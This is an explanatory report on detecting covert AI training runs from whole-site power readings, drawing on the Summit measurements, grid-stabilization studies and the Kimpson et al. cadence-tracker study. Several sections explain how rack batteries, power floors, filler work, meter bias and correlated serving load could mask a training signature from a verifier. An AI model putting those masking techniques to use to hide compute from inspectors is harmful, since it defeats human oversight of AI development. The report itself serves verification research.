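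*From Grid to Chip* (2026) describes cooling systems with thermal storage, which can shift their demand by hours. The electricity such a system uses at 3 p.m. may go toward removing heat the racks gave off that morning, so the verifier should place the heat meter on the rack side of the storage tank. Air-cooled equipment on the same feeds needs a separate estimate because its heat never enters the water.

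### Swings and delays on Summit

Some of the best measurements of a cooling plant alongside known jobs come from the Summit supercomputer. *Revealing Power, Energy and Thermal Dynamics of a 200PF Pre-Exascale Supercomputer* (Shin, Oles and colleagues, 2021) combines a year of power readings from all 4,626 of Summit's machines with the scheduler's records of more than 840,000 jobs and cooling plant data recorded about every 15 seconds. The supercomputer drew 2.5 megawatts when idle, 5 to 6 on average and 13 at its peak.

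Large jobs moved that total abruptly. Between late July and the end of September 2020 the researchers counted 31 sudden rises of 5 megawatts or more, including four of 7 megawatts, and the climb to peak power could take only tens of seconds. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's own account of the work says large swings made up under 2% of the year's running time. About 97% of jobs never had a rise or fall of more than 868 watts per machine, the study's threshold for an abrupt change. A verifier trying to estimate the size of jobs from steps in the total would therefore often have had no step to measure.

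The cooling plant responds to the temperature of the returning water, so it began to remove more heat only about a minute after the load rose. The 7-megawatt rises typically began to subside after two minutes, so the plant ran at its old level for about half of each one. When the load fell, the plant reduced its cooling more slowly than it had increased it.

A fixed ratio of facility power to computing power is unreliable when computing power changes suddenly, because the overhead takes time to catch up. Summit's average ratio was 1.11. Suppose computing power jumps from 5 to 12 megawatts while the overhead is still 0.55. The site total is then 12.55 megawatts, and dividing it by 1.11 gives an estimate of 11.3 megawatts for computing, which is 0.7 too low. The ratio also varies by season, and Summit's summer average was 1.22. For a steady computing load of 5.5 megawatts, the overhead would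 double from 0.6 megawatts at the average ratio to 1.2 in summer.

The sum of the machines' own sensor readings differed from the readings of the main switchboard meters by 11% on average, and the gap varied from one switchboard to the next. However, the rises and falls matched in both timing and size. Measurements of changes in power therefore appear more reliable than measurements of its level. This is a problem for a verifier, because a steady covert job shows up only in the level.

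Summit's data are less useful for studying the rhythm of training. Shin and colleagues averaged the readings over ten-second windows before analyzing them, so nothing that repeats faster than once every 20 seconds could appear. Summit also ran mostly scientific simulations. Shin and colleagues doubted that anyone could predict the machine's power from its past power alone, and thought that information about the applications and the schedule would explain it best. That probably holds for AI data centers too. At a monitored site, that information comes from the operator.

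### Smoothing for the grid's sake

Operators also deliberately flatten the power draw of training to protect the grid, a good reason unrelated to inspectors. In *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters*, a paper from Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA, Choukse, Warrier and colleagues (2025) find that the power swings of a large training job are concentrated between 0.2 and 3 cycles a second. Parts of the grid naturally oscillate in the same range: long transmission lines below one cycle a second, and generators close to each other at 1 to 2.5. A load that varies at one of these frequencies can build up an oscillation, much as small, well-timed pushes send a playground swing higher. In January 2019 an unstable power-plant unit in Florida, driving the grid with about 200 megawatts, set off an oscillation that stopped only when the unit went offline.

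*Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* simulates seven one-gigawatt data centers on a model of the western North American grid. Power swings from training at near one cycle a second produced sustained oscillations in generator frequency of up to about 0.2 hertz from peak to trough. The oscillations were worse when three larger data centers drew the same total load.

Utilities can therefore limit how fast a site's load rises or falls, how much it fluctuates over short periods, and how strongly it oscillates within a band of frequencies. Choukse and colleagues give the example of 0.1 to 20 cycles a second. *Source Side Mitigation of AI Datacenter Power Fluctuations* (2026) also describes connection requirements that limit the size of oscillations at each frequency. The usual training cadence lies inside the 0.1 to 20 cycle band, so the utility is asking the operator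 to remove the feature a verifier would look for. A flat reading from a new site may mean only that the operator has kept to its connection agreement.

Some smoothing methods change how much power the chips themselves draw. *Balance of power* (Gan and Ranganathan, 2025) reports that at Google, where cluster power swings by tens of megawatts, a change to the compiler for its AI chips cut the swings by nearly half and reduced performance by less than 1%. Ardestani and colleagues describe "gap filling" at Meta, which runs extra work to keep power up during the pauses and can be turned on with a single setting. Choukse and colleagues built a version that can hold a GPU at its full rated power, and they reduced the slowdown to less than 5%. NVIDIA's GB200 chips have a built-in power floor, adjustable up to 90% of rated power. In a simulation using a recording of real training, the 90% setting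 used 10.5% more energy.

Energy storage can smooth a rack's power draw without changing how the chips run. A battery or a bank of capacitors supplies part of the power while the chips compute and recharges while they communicate. NVIDIA's *How New GB300 NVL72 Features Provide Steady Power for AI* describes rack power supplies with 65 joules of storage per GPU, where capacitors fill about half the casing. On a rack that was training a language model, variations in input power were "largely eliminated" and peak demand fell by 30%, though these are the vendor's measurements of its own product. Other designs also smooth power within the rack. *EasyRider* stretches millisecond changes in power over thirty seconds or more, and *Active Filter Design for Buffering Datacenter-Scale Power Fluctuations from Training AI* (2026) builds its filter into rack power supplies so that a campus doesn't need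 central storage. According to a study reviewed in *From Grid to Chip*, the backup batteries that most sites already own may also smooth power cheaply.

A larger energy store smooths out more of the power swing. Take a GPU that draws 1,000 watts while computing and 700 while communicating, and computes for 65% of a one-second cycle. To hold the supply at the GPU's average of 895 watts, the store must provide 105 watts for 0.65 seconds, or 68 joules, which is close to what NVIDIA installs. If the GPU's power fell by 80% instead of 30%, the store would have to provide 182 joules. With the 30% drop but a ten-second cycle, it would have to provide about 680. Deep or slow swings should therefore still reach an outside meter, though weakened. The changes in power when a job starts or ends are even harder to absorb, and Choukse and colleagues doubt that a store big enough for such rare events would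 pay for itself. *Grid Integration of AI Data Centers* (2026) similarly notes that supercapacitors can absorb swings shorter than a second but cannot supply power for minutes.

Partial smoothing may do little to stop a verifier from detecting training. In simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, a filter that removed half of the swing near the cadence lowered the detection rate by at most two percentage points. Removing 90% or more of it at the least favorable cadences roughly halved the rate. They did not simulate a store large enough to flatten the load completely, but they accept that such a store would erase the signature at an outside meter, making training look like any other constant load.

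Energy storage would preserve average power, apart from losses, because it returns the energy it takes in. A power floor distorts the average more because it adds energy that does no useful computing. Anyone converting megawatt-hours into arithmetic operations would then overestimate how much computing was done.

Sudden load changes can also cause voltage spikes or sags for other customers on the grid, as NVIDIA notes. A tenant might therefore detect the pattern of a neighbor's load from the voltage on a shared feed. But every load on the line affects that voltage, so the measurement has the same attribution problem as the shared meter.

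### A meter on the other side of the store

An energy store that flattens the load has to absorb the swing itself, so a verifier may still be able to measure it. Suppose the chips in one hall alternate between 10 and 7 megawatts, spending equal time at each, while a battery holds the feed at 8.5. The battery must supply 1.5 megawatts in one phase and take in 1.5 in the next. Kimpson and colleagues propose placing a meter either between the store and the chips, where it would record the original 10 and 7, or on the store's own connection, where it would record the same 3-megawatt swing inverted. The second may give the clearer signal, because the steady part of the load never passes through the battery. Either meter must read fast enough to follow the changes. If several tenants share the battery, its power flow again combines the effects of all their jobs.

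How practical this is depends on where the energy is stored. With one battery per building or per row, a few extra meters outside the racks would be enough. But Choukse and colleagues conclude that the rack is the best place for storage, partly because alternating current is already converted to direct current there, and NVIDIA's product follows that design. At a site the size of Meta's, the verifier would then need to meter about 2,300 racks, on the direct-current side of the power supplies. Operators may eventually have their own fast instruments, since Choukse and colleagues recommend continuously monitoring power waveforms across a site for early signs of resonance, but those instruments would belong to the party under inspection.

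Neither meter helps when the smoothing happens at the chips. If filler work or a power floor keeps a GPU near its rated power, the load on the cable to that GPU is nearly flat too, so there is nowhere outside the chip to measure an unsmoothed signal. GB200's power floor can't remove the swings completely. Choukse and colleagues calculate that power can still move between 90% and 110% of the rated level, which could leave a swing of up to 20 megawatts on a 100-megawatt job. Combining the floor with rack storage, as they recommend for the grid's sake, would leave a much smaller swing. A verifier therefore needs to know which smoothing equipment and settings a site uses before treating a flat reading as evidence that no training is running.

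## How large a covert job can be before it stands out from the background

A covert job can show up on a power meter either by keeping the site's total power above what the declared work explains or by making it rise and fall at the rhythm of a training run. Either effect has to stand out from the background noise, meaning everything in the reading that the verifier can't predict and that the covert job didn't cause.

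Independent fluctuations come from unrelated events, such as one server receiving a long prompt just as another finishes an answer, and they partly cancel in the total. Common variation, such as the evening peak in demand, moves many workloads in the same direction at once, so adding more servers doesn't dilute it. Constant bias is an error with the same size and direction in every reading, as when a meter always reads 0.5% low or a verifier's reference curve overstates a declared job's power draw.

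Errors can cancel when averaged across servers, over time, or both, but a bias remains after either kind of averaging. A heat wave raises the cooling load in every hall at once, so averaging across servers doesn't remove its effect, but it ends after a week and averaging over a longer period can remove most of it.

### From megawatts to operations

Suppose a site draws about 100 megawatts and a covert job uses 1% of that, or 1 megawatt. If each accelerator in the job accounts for 1.4 kilowatts at the feed, including its share of server power, cooling and losses, the job has about 700 accelerators. All figures for this site, here and below, are calculated from stated assumptions, not measured.

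The figure of 1.4 kilowatts per chip is realistic for Nvidia's H100. Vercellino and colleagues cite a manufacturer's rating of 10.2 kilowatts for an H100 server, which normally has eight chips, so each chip accounts for about 1.3 kilowatts before overhead. They also cite tests in which such a server peaked at 8.4 kilowatts during training. At that draw, the same megawatt would run nearly 870 chips, so the estimate of 700 may be too low.

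The total number of operations a job performs is the number of chips times the peak rate of each chip, the share of that peak the job achieves, and the running time in seconds. At a peak of 10¹⁵ operations a second per chip and 40% use, the 1-megawatt job performs about 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations over 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds.

Training thresholds in two laws give a sense of scale. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, unless its developer shows otherwise. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 sets its threshold at 10²⁶. Crossing either threshold triggers legal duties, but neither law bans the training. The 1-megawatt job would need about 405 days to reach 10²⁵ operations and about 11 years to reach 10²⁶.

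Newer chips shorten those times. The total power supply at Meta's site works out to 1.8 kilowatts per GB200 GPU. Nvidia rates these GPUs at roughly 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic and twice that in 8-bit arithmetic, which is less precise but usable for much of a training run. The table keeps the assumption of 40% use.

| Chip (arithmetic, 40% use) | Chips per MW | Operations per MW in 90 days | MW to reach 10²⁵ in 90 days | MW to reach 10²⁶ in 90 days |
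|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ a second, 1.4 kW | 714 | 2.2 × 10²⁴ | 4.5 | 45 |
| GB200, 16-bit, 1.8 kW | 553 | 4.3 × 10²⁴ | 2.3 | 23 |
| GB200, 8-bit, 1.8 kW | 553 | 8.6 × 10²⁴ | 1.2 | 12 |

A run that reaches 10²⁶ operations in 90 days takes between an eighth and nearly half of the site's power, which would be hard to miss. A run that reaches 10²⁵ in the same time may need little more than 1%. The thresholds are fixed numbers of operations, but newer chips do more operations per unit of energy, so an error of 1 megawatt matters more with each generation. Converting power to operations also gives only a central estimate, because operations per unit of energy vary with how the operator runs the chips.

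### Averaging the level over 90 days

The level test uses the residual, which is the measured total power minus what the declared workloads should draw. Suppose that on a site with no covert job, the daily average of the residual varies around zero with a standard deviation of 1 megawatt, and that errors are independent from day to day.

Averaging over n independent days divides the standard deviation by √n, so after 90 days it is 1/√90, or about 0.1 megawatts. If the errors follow a bell curve, 5% of them lie more than 1.645 standard deviations above zero, so an alarm threshold of 0.17 megawatts gives a false-alarm rate of 5%. The verifier will catch a job 95% of the time if it raises the average residual to another 0.17 megawatts above that threshold, which takes a steady job of about 0.35 megawatts. On the first row's assumptions, such a job uses 250 chips and performs 8 × 10²³ operations,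 far below either legal threshold. For a false-alarm rate of 1% and a detection rate of 99%, the smallest job the verifier can count on catching rises to 0.49 megawatts.

The simple test's apparently excellent result depends on a demanding assumption, that the error is only 1 megawatt a day. Vercellino and colleagues simulated a year at a 1-megawatt inference site, using request patterns published by Microsoft and power readings from single servers. When the site ran at 60% of capacity on average, its power had a mean of 0.53 megawatts and a standard deviation of 0.15 megawatts, or 28% of the mean. At 80% of capacity, the standard deviation was 20% of the mean. At a site averaging 100 megawatts, the same percentages would be 20 to 28 megawatts.

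Much of this variation follows the time of day, so a daily average removes it. The difference between weekdays and weekends remains, along with seasonal changes and growth in the service. A verifier could subtract these too if it knew how many requests the site handled each day, but that number comes from the operator. An operator who overstated its traffic would raise the expected draw and lower the residual. The 0.35 megawatt figure therefore depends on the declared traffic as much as on the meter readings.

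The errors are also probably not independent from day to day. If each error lasted a week, the 90 days would contain only about 13 independent readings, and the smallest job detectable at 5% error rates would grow from 0.35 to 0.92 megawatts. Reading the meter more often wouldn't help, because all readings taken during the same heat wave share the same error. An error that lasts all summer, such as an outdated figure for the cooling load, biases all 90 days by the same amount.

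### Why a small bias matters more than a large random error

A meter that reads 0.5 megawatts low, a bias half the size of the daily random error, can hide a covert job of 0.5 megawatts. The job brings the average residual back to zero, so the verifier has no more reason for an alarm than at an innocent site with an unbiased meter. If the meter instead reads 0.5 megawatts high, an innocent site sets off the alarm almost every time.

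A verifier usually won't know the direction of the bias. If it knows only that the bias is at most 0.5 megawatts either way, it has to raise its threshold to 0.67 megawatts to keep false alarms at 5%. It can then reliably detect only jobs of 1.35 megawatts or more, because the meter may be reading low. Watching for longer lowers that figure towards 1 megawatt, but not below it.

The difference is clearer in energy. When independent errors add up, their variances add. If each day's error has a standard deviation of σ megawatts, the variance of the total after T days is Tσ², and its standard deviation is σ√T megawatt-days. (A megawatt-day is the energy of 1 megawatt running for a day.) A steady job of p megawatts adds pT megawatt-days over the same period. At 5% error rates, the verifier catches it when

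pT ≥ 3.29 σ√T

so the energy that can stay hidden grows with the square root of time, while the power of the largest hidden job shrinks as 1/√T. A bias of b megawatts adds b every day. The energy it conceals is bT, which grows in proportion to time, and the power of the hidden job doesn't shrink at all.

| Time watched (arithmetic, first chip above) | Energy needed for detection, daily errors of 1 MW | Energy concealed by a bias of 0.5 MW |
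|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 31 MW-days (0.8 × 10²⁴ operations) | 45 MW-days (1.1 × 10²⁴) |
| 1 year | 63 MW-days (1.6 × 10²⁴) | 183 MW-days (4.5 × 10²⁴) |
| 3 years | 109 MW-days (2.7 × 10²⁴) | 548 MW-days (1.4 × 10²⁵) |

A job that stayed just below detection would take about 41 years to reach 10²⁵ operations if only the random error hid it, but 810 days if the bias hid it. With GB200 chips and 16-bit arithmetic, it would take 11 years with only the random error and 419 days with the bias.

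Known biases are often larger than half a percent. Vercellino and colleagues cite Nvidia's documentation for an error of about 5% in its chips' power readings. If a verifier estimated the site's expected draw from such readings and they all erred in the same direction, the estimate would be off by 5 megawatts. That is more than the 4.5 megawatts a covert job would need to reach 10²⁵ operations in 90 days, even with the older chip.

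Predicting serving power from traffic can introduce errors of similar size. *From Servers to Sites* compares its simulated power with recordings from real servers. The typical error in total energy was between 0.6% and 4.5% for conventional models and about 11% for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each piece of text. Random timing mismatches average out over many servers, as the paper notes, but a systematic modelling error does not. A fleet running the same model on the same hardware would probably repeat much the same error across thousands of servers.

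A verifier can get around a bias by comparing two periods instead of relying on the absolute level. If the bias stays the same, subtracting one 90-day average from another removes it, and with the independent daily errors above, the verifier could detect a new job of about 0.49 megawatts. But the subtraction also hides any covert job that ran throughout both periods, unless the verifier can make the operator shut the site down or run it in a known state.

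Nuclear inspectors have the same difficulty at large plants. They compare the material that entered a plant with what left and what remains, and any gap could be either theft or measurement error. The 2001 edition of the International Atomic Energy Agency's (IAEA) *Safeguards Glossary* gives 8 kilograms as the approximate amount of plutonium from which someone might make a nuclear explosive. For a plant that separates plutonium from spent fuel, it gives 1% as the expected standard deviation of the material balance. At a plant that handles 8,000 kilograms a year, 1% is 80 kilograms. If inspectors accept a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 5% chance of missing a real loss, the smallest loss the yearly balance would reliably show is about 260 kilograms, or 33 times the amount that might make an explosive. That amount is fixed while the measurement error grows with the plant, so the IAEA supplements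 the accounts with seals, cameras and other checks. Measurement error also grows with the size of a data center. On a 1-gigawatt site, a bias of 0.5% would be 5 megawatts, enough for the older chip to reach 10²⁵ operations in 81 days.

### Synchronized chips against independent servers

A constant bias does not affect the rhythm test, which compares the strength of a pulse with the fluctuation around it and does not use the average level. The chips in a training run raise and lower their power draw together, so the total draw of a run on N chips swings N times as much as that of one chip.

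Serving fleets consist of replicas, separate copies of a model that each run on their own group of chips. If M replicas fluctuate independently, their variances add, so the standard deviation of their total is only √M times that of one replica. Kimpson and colleagues use both this rule and the one for training. Small-scale measurements by Vercellino and colleagues support the training rule. They ran language-model fine-tuning and image-model training on up to 16 servers with four H100s each, and in both cases the standard deviation of the power grew in proportion to the number of servers.

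This example assumes that each chip in the covert job on the 100-megawatt site swings by 0.3 kilowatts, roughly the 30% drop during synchronization that Kimpson and colleagues use, for a chip that draws about 1 kilowatt. The job's 700 chips together swing by 210 kilowatts. The rest of the site runs 8,750 serving replicas of eight chips each, which draw 98 megawatts at 1.4 kilowatts a chip. Each replica draws 11.2 kilowatts, with a standard deviation of 10%, or 1.12 kilowatts.

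If the 8,750 serving replicas fluctuate independently, each with a standard deviation of 1.12 kilowatts, their combined load has a standard deviation of 1.12 × √8,750, or 105 kilowatts, compared with 9.8 megawatts if they all fluctuated in step. In the independent case, the covert job is 1% of the site's load, but its swing is twice the standard deviation of the other 99%.

A swing and a standard deviation are different measures, however. A load that spends equal time at two levels 210 kilowatts apart has a standard deviation of 105 kilowatts, so by the same measure, the power draw of the job and the serving fleet varies by about the same amount.

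The job can still stand out because its variation is concentrated near one frequency. Kimpson and colleagues model most serving fluctuation as spread between 0.1 and 4 cycles a second. They also let the length of a training iteration vary by about 10%, which spreads a pulse of one cycle a second over a band about 0.063 cycles a second wide. If the serving variance is spread evenly across its range, this band contains 1.6% of it, which reduces the background's standard deviation from 105 kilowatts to 13. The band also contains about 40% of the job's variance, giving the job a standard deviation of 67 kilowatts there, about five times the background's.

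Next, suppose the whole serving fleet also shares a variation of 1% of its 98-megawatt power draw, or 980 kilowatts, spread over the same range of frequencies.

| Standard deviation (arithmetic) | At all frequencies | In the band around the cadence |
|---|---|---|
| Covert job, 700 chips | 105 kW | 67 kW |
| Serving, 10% independent fluctuation | 105 kW | 13 kW |
| Serving, with 1% common variation added | 986 kW | 125 kW |

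The background near the cadence is now nearly twice as strong as the job, reversing the earlier result. The job would need about 1,300 chips, or 1.8 megawatts, to match it. Even half a percent of common variation would make the background as strong as the 700-chip job. These figures mark where the job and the background are equal. They are not detection limits, because a method that pools many stretches of recording, as Kimpson and colleagues' cadence tracker does, may find a pulse somewhat weaker than its surroundings.

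The general formula shows how such a small common part comes to dominate. If each of M replicas has an independent fluctuation a and a shared fluctuation c, the standard deviation of their total is

√(Ma² + M²c²)

The independent and common terms are equal when the number of replicas, M, is (a/c)². With 10% independent and 1% common variation, this happens at 100 replicas, or about 1.1 megawatts of serving, and the common term is larger at any bigger site. Making a site four times as large doubles the size of the job it can conceal if all the variation is independent, but nearly quadruples it if there is also common variation.

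Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) simulated the corresponding experiment in *Smoothing the Ramp, Not the Peak*. They recorded the power drawn by a consumer graphics card as it ran a language model serving requests, then built a fleet of 10,000 virtual servers from 30-second pieces of those recordings. They wanted to know how fast a utility's reserves would have to respond to keep up with the fleet's steepest rises and falls in power. Every server had its own recording and starting point in one set of runs, while in others some of the servers followed the same recording at the same time.

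| Share of servers in step | Increase predicted by adding variances (arithmetic) | Increase found by Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.4 times | 2 times |
| 5% | 5 times | 8 times |
| 20% | 20 times | 32 times |
| All | 100 times | about 158 times |

The simulated increases are about 1.5 times the simple prediction, probably because a single server has occasional abrupt jumps, which a sum of independent servers smooths out but a synchronized group preserves. If so, the formula above is somewhat optimistic for a verifier.

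The first version of the paper also accidentally included an example of common variation. Each recording began with about five seconds in which the server's power climbed from roughly 300 to 410 watts. Li and colleagues gave the virtual servers random starting points from the same range, so a trace of that climb appeared in the total as if the whole fleet's power had changed together. This trace reached 2.9 megawatts a minute, as large as many of the values they were estimating. They fixed the problem by discarding the first eight seconds of each recording. A verifier who builds a simulated background from a few short recordings could easily make the same mistake.

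### Do serving loads vary independently?

Over a day, the power draws of inference servers clearly don't vary independently. *From Servers to Sites* simulated a hall of 240 inference servers driven by a day of Microsoft's real request traffic. The standard deviation of power was 58.3% of the mean for one server and 12.7% for the hall. If the servers had varied independently, the hall's figure would have been 58.3% divided by √240, or 3.8%. The simulation shifted each server's traffic by a random amount of time to make the servers less alike, but the daily rise and fall in demand was still visible in the hall's power.

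This slow variation is a problem for the level test but hardly affects the rhythm test. A load that changes over hours has almost no variation near one cycle per second, so even a 12% daily swing needn't hide a pulse at that rate. The rhythm test is affected more by how much the servers' loads rise and fall together from second to second.

Request traffic gives some reason for concern. *DualScale* (Basit, Liu and colleagues, 2026) divided a seven-day record of requests to Microsoft's Azure service into windows of different lengths and measured how much the request rate varied between windows. The variance divided by the mean was 1.4 for windows of a tenth of a second and about 0.7 for windows of roughly an hour. If requests had arrived independently at a constant average rate, lengthening the window from 0.1 to 1,000 seconds would have reduced the variance 10,000-fold, but the variance only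 halved.

The remaining half is largely the daily cycle, which is present in both short and long windows. The faster half includes both real bursts and the ordinary randomness of independent arrivals, which the published figures don't separate. Bursts of requests to a shared service are likely to affect many replicas together, because the service spreads them among its servers. Basit and colleagues' record counts requests, not watts, so it doesn't show how much of this variation reaches the power feed.

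Several things weaken the link between incoming requests and power draw. Basit and colleagues describe prompt reading as bursty but answer generation as much smoother, because each request stays on the server for many steps. A busy server also has little room to draw more power. In Vercellino and colleagues' tests, a server with four H100s leveled off near 2.8 kilowatts, well below its rated 3.5 kilowatts, at a steady 25 prompts a second, and more requests mostly meant longer waits. *Workload composition smooths aggregate power demand while sustaining short-horizon ramps* finds the same effect in its model, where large bursts stop producing proportionally large changes in power when the site is nearly full.

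Operators have good reason not to run that close to full, though. In Vercellino and colleagues' simulation, a site at 80% average use failed to serve about 15% of requests within its limits on delay. A fleet with enough spare capacity to answer promptly also has room for its power to rise with each burst of requests. Even the saturated servers' power sometimes dropped suddenly during a test. If these drops are independent across servers, they mostly cancel out, but tests on one server at a time can't establish whether they are.

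The operator's software can also add variation that is shared across servers. The system that Basit and colleagues built recalculates the arrangement and clock speeds of a whole group of servers at intervals such as five minutes, so one decision can change the power of many servers together. Li and colleagues list other events that would change the power of many servers at once, including sudden surges in traffic, moving work off failed equipment and starting batch jobs in coordination. Their recordings contained none of these events, so the fleet of independent servers in their simulation is a best case.

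Changes made for users' convenience can also alter the background. Li and colleagues studied chunked prefill, a common default in serving software that breaks long prompts into pieces so that other users don't have to wait. Compared with processing each prompt whole, using small pieces reduced the fleet's steepest power changes by about 24% under heavy load when the servers were independent, and by 16% when they were all in step. Peak power hardly changed. If a verifier had recorded the site's normal fluctuation before such an update, that baseline would no longer be accurate.

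Batch inference is the hardest case. It processes a fixed collection of prompts with no user waiting, so the operator can start it on many servers at once. In tests by Vercellino and colleagues, a batch raised a server's power almost immediately and kept it high for 10 to 85 seconds. Thousands of servers doing this together would produce large steps in the site's total power. Kimpson and colleagues warn that batch inference may also repeat synchronized rounds of computing and data transfer, which would give it a cycle like training's. Batch inference would then raise the background near the cadence by the N rule rather than the √M rule.

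Dependence between workloads can also make the site's total power steadier. When batch jobs fill the chips that inference leaves idle, as in *Workload composition*, total power varies less at intermediate mixes than it would with either kind of work alone. A verifier who added up the separate fluctuations as if they were independent would overestimate the noise and set the alarm threshold too high. The right threshold would also change with the schedule, because the steadying effect depends on how full the site is and how often jobs can pause.

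Kimpson and colleagues allow for a noisy background by modelling all the serving as one replica with large fluctuations, instead of many small replicas whose fluctuations partly cancel. For a large fleet, this is close to assuming that all the servers fluctuate together, which makes detection harder for their method. But in their standard test the training run accounts for nine-tenths of the site's peak power, so the method's success there gives little indication of whether it would detect a job that accounts for 1%.

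None of these studies measured a large serving fleet with a fast meter outside the machines. The fleet results come from simulations, and the power measurements come from individual servers, through software that reads the chips' own sensors. On Li and colleagues' graphics cards, those sensors updated only about every half second and may have averaged over as much as a full second, which would blur the variation that matters near a training cadence, though data-center chips may report faster. It is therefore unknown whether second-to-second common variation in a real fleet is closer to 0.1% or 1%, and on the 100-megawatt site that difference decides whether the 700-chip job stands out.

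## Detecting a training run in a whole-site power reading

Kimpson and colleagues have produced the most complete study so far of detecting training from the rhythm of its power draw at a facility meter. They released it as a preprint on October 23, 2026, and it appears not to have been revised as of late November. They ask whether a site that claims to be serving a model is using most of its power to train one instead, which is an easier question than whether a 700-chip job stands out on a 100-megawatt site. They simulated all the power readings because they had no access to real ones.

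### The simulated site

Nine workloads run behind one power meter. A dominant workload has 90% of the site's peak computing power, four small training jobs share another 5%, and four fine-tuning jobs, which adapt finished models to particular tasks, share the last 5%. The dominant workload is inference at a compliant site and a training run at a violating site, with similar smaller jobs running at both.

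In the study's main tests, the covert run and the serving fleet never run together, although they probably would at a working data center.

The training half of the simulation comes from *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*, where Ko and Zhu built it to study the grid. Each run has a base cadence f₀ somewhere between 0.5 and 1.5 cycles a second, and each iteration lasts

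T = 1 / [f₀(1 + ξ)]

where ξ is a new random number every time, with a standard deviation of 0.1. Power drops by 30% on average after each high-power phase, as noted earlier. Fine-tuning jobs pulse more slowly, at 0.3 to 0.7 cycles a second, but their power drops by 80%.

Ko and Zhu took the cadence from reports that linked data centers to grid oscillations near one cycle a second, and most of the other figures from published studies of GPUs. No measurement supports the 90% share, which they call an educated estimate based partly on discussions with data center developers. They could compare the simulated power with public recordings only in general appearance, though researchers at Amazon's cloud business and Meta told them it matched their experience. They left out inference because they regarded it as small, intermittent and housed on separate equipment, so the original model was not meant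 for a site that mixes training and serving.

Kimpson and colleagues added a slow drift to the dominant run's cadence. Every iteration of a large job waits for the slowest chip, so an overheating GPU or a congested network link can slow the whole run by tens of percent, for anything from tens of seconds to hours. The simulation multiplies f₀ by a factor g, which starts at 1 and changes a little with each iteration:

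gᵢ − 1 = 0.98(gᵢ₋₁ − 1) + εᵢ

Here ε is a small random shock. Each iteration keeps 98% of the previous deviation, so a deviation takes about 34 iterations to halve and the cadence changes gradually.

They also had to build the inference load themselves. It combines a constant load at half of peak power with random fluctuations at 0.1 to 4 cycles a second, which have a standard deviation of 40% of peak. The size of these fluctuations changes over several seconds to represent uneven work in mixture-of-experts models. Short pulses, one every 12.5 seconds on average, represent the reading of new prompts. The researchers chose these amplitudes themselves and deliberately set them high.

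### Following a rhythm that drifts

A test for a sharp peak at one frequency misses a signal whose frequency changes. Kimpson and colleagues therefore used Viterbi tracking, a method from passive sonar and gravitational-wave astronomy that follows a weak signal as its frequency changes.

The tracker subtracts the average from a five-minute recording and cuts the result into 36 frames of 16 seconds, each overlapping the next by half. It then calculates each frame's power spectrum, which shows how much of the fluctuation occurs at each frequency. A 16-second frame gives frequency bins 1/16 of a cycle per second wide, and the tracker uses the 23 bins between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles per second.

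It then compares each bin with the median bin in the same frame. If S(k, j) is the strength of the fluctuation in bin k of frame j, the contrast is

L(k, j) = ln[S(k, j) / median of frame j]

A bin at the median has a contrast of 0, and a bin ten times as strong has a contrast of 2.3. If the whole load fluctuates twice as much, every bin and the median rise by the same factor, so the contrasts stay the same.

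Finally, the tracker looks for the best path through the frames, choosing one bin from each. A path gains the contrast of every bin it passes through and pays a penalty λ for every bin it moves up or down between frames. The score is

V = (1/N) × max [ Σ L(kⱼ, j) − λ Σ |kⱼ − kⱼ₋₁| ]

where N is the number of frames, kⱼ is the bin chosen in frame j, λ is 1, and the maximum is over all possible paths. There are about 10⁴⁹ of these, but the tracker doesn't have to try them all. For each bin it keeps only the best path that ends there, then extends those 23 paths to the next frame.

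Suppose a training rhythm is eight times as strong as the median in every frame. With a steady cadence, it scores ln 8, or 2.08. If the cadence moves by one bin between every pair of frames, the path incurs 35 penalties over 36 frames and scores 1.11. The alarm threshold for a 1% false-alarm rate is about 0.91, so both runs would set off the alarm. The best path for inference only connects chance peaks, and it scores 0.73 in the example that Kimpson and colleagues plot.

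### Detection rates and the meter they require

The tracker detected every training run when the drift in cadence had a standard deviation of up to 0.4 cycles a second. It detected 99% of runs at 0.8 and 96% at 1.5, which is larger than the cadence itself, at about one cycle a second.

The fixed-frequency tests failed at much lower drift. A test for a spectral peak detected 98% of runs with no drift, 59% at a drift of 0.1 and 23% at 0.4. Another test, which needs the pulse to stay in phase for the full five minutes, never detected more than 3%, because random variation between iterations puts the pulse out of phase even without drift. A benchmark given the average spectra of both kinds of site, which no real verifier would have, detected every run. The tracker's imperfections therefore lowered its detection rate by at most four percentage points.

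The 1% false-alarm rate is a rough estimate. Each detection rate comes from 200 recordings of sites with a training run and 200 of sites without one, with the threshold set so that at most two of the recordings without a run trigger the alarm. Two false alarms in 200 recordings are consistent with a true rate of about 0.3% to 3.6%.

To keep the detection rate at roughly 90% or more, the meter has to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, detection fell to 33%. With a one-second averaging window, it fell to 32% even when the meter took 20 readings a second. Averaging over τ seconds reduces a cycle that repeats f times a second to

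|sin(πfτ) / (πfτ)|

of its original size. For one cycle a second, a half-second window leaves 64% of the swing. A one-second window leaves nothing, because every reading then covers one complete cycle.

Two readings a second are normally too few to follow a cadence above one cycle a second. The tracker can do so in the simulation because a faster cycle appears at a false, lower frequency, so 1.2 cycles a second, for example, appears as 0.8. Many meters filter out these false frequencies, and Kimpson and colleagues calculate that a meter with a sharp filter would need about 3.4 readings a second to cover the whole search band.

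Ordinary instruments report more slowly than that. Meta's rack power supplies, which average over one second and log every few seconds, would not meet either condition. For a trial described in *Power-Flexible AI Data Centers* (2026), the cloud company Nebius provided rack readings at intervals of 20 seconds and one minute. UK Power Networks, a grid company, has half-hourly figures for 96 data center sites, according to Computer Weekly's *Data dive*. Each figure would average over about 1,800 cycles of a typical run.

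The problem is mostly in how often meters report, though. *Green500* (2026) describes rack power units on a research cluster that sample 4,000 times a second internally but report only one figure each second. The strictest measurement level of the Green500, which ranks supercomputers by efficiency, calls for sampling the whole system 5,000 times a second. Two to four readings a second from a verifier's own meter is a modest rate by comparison.

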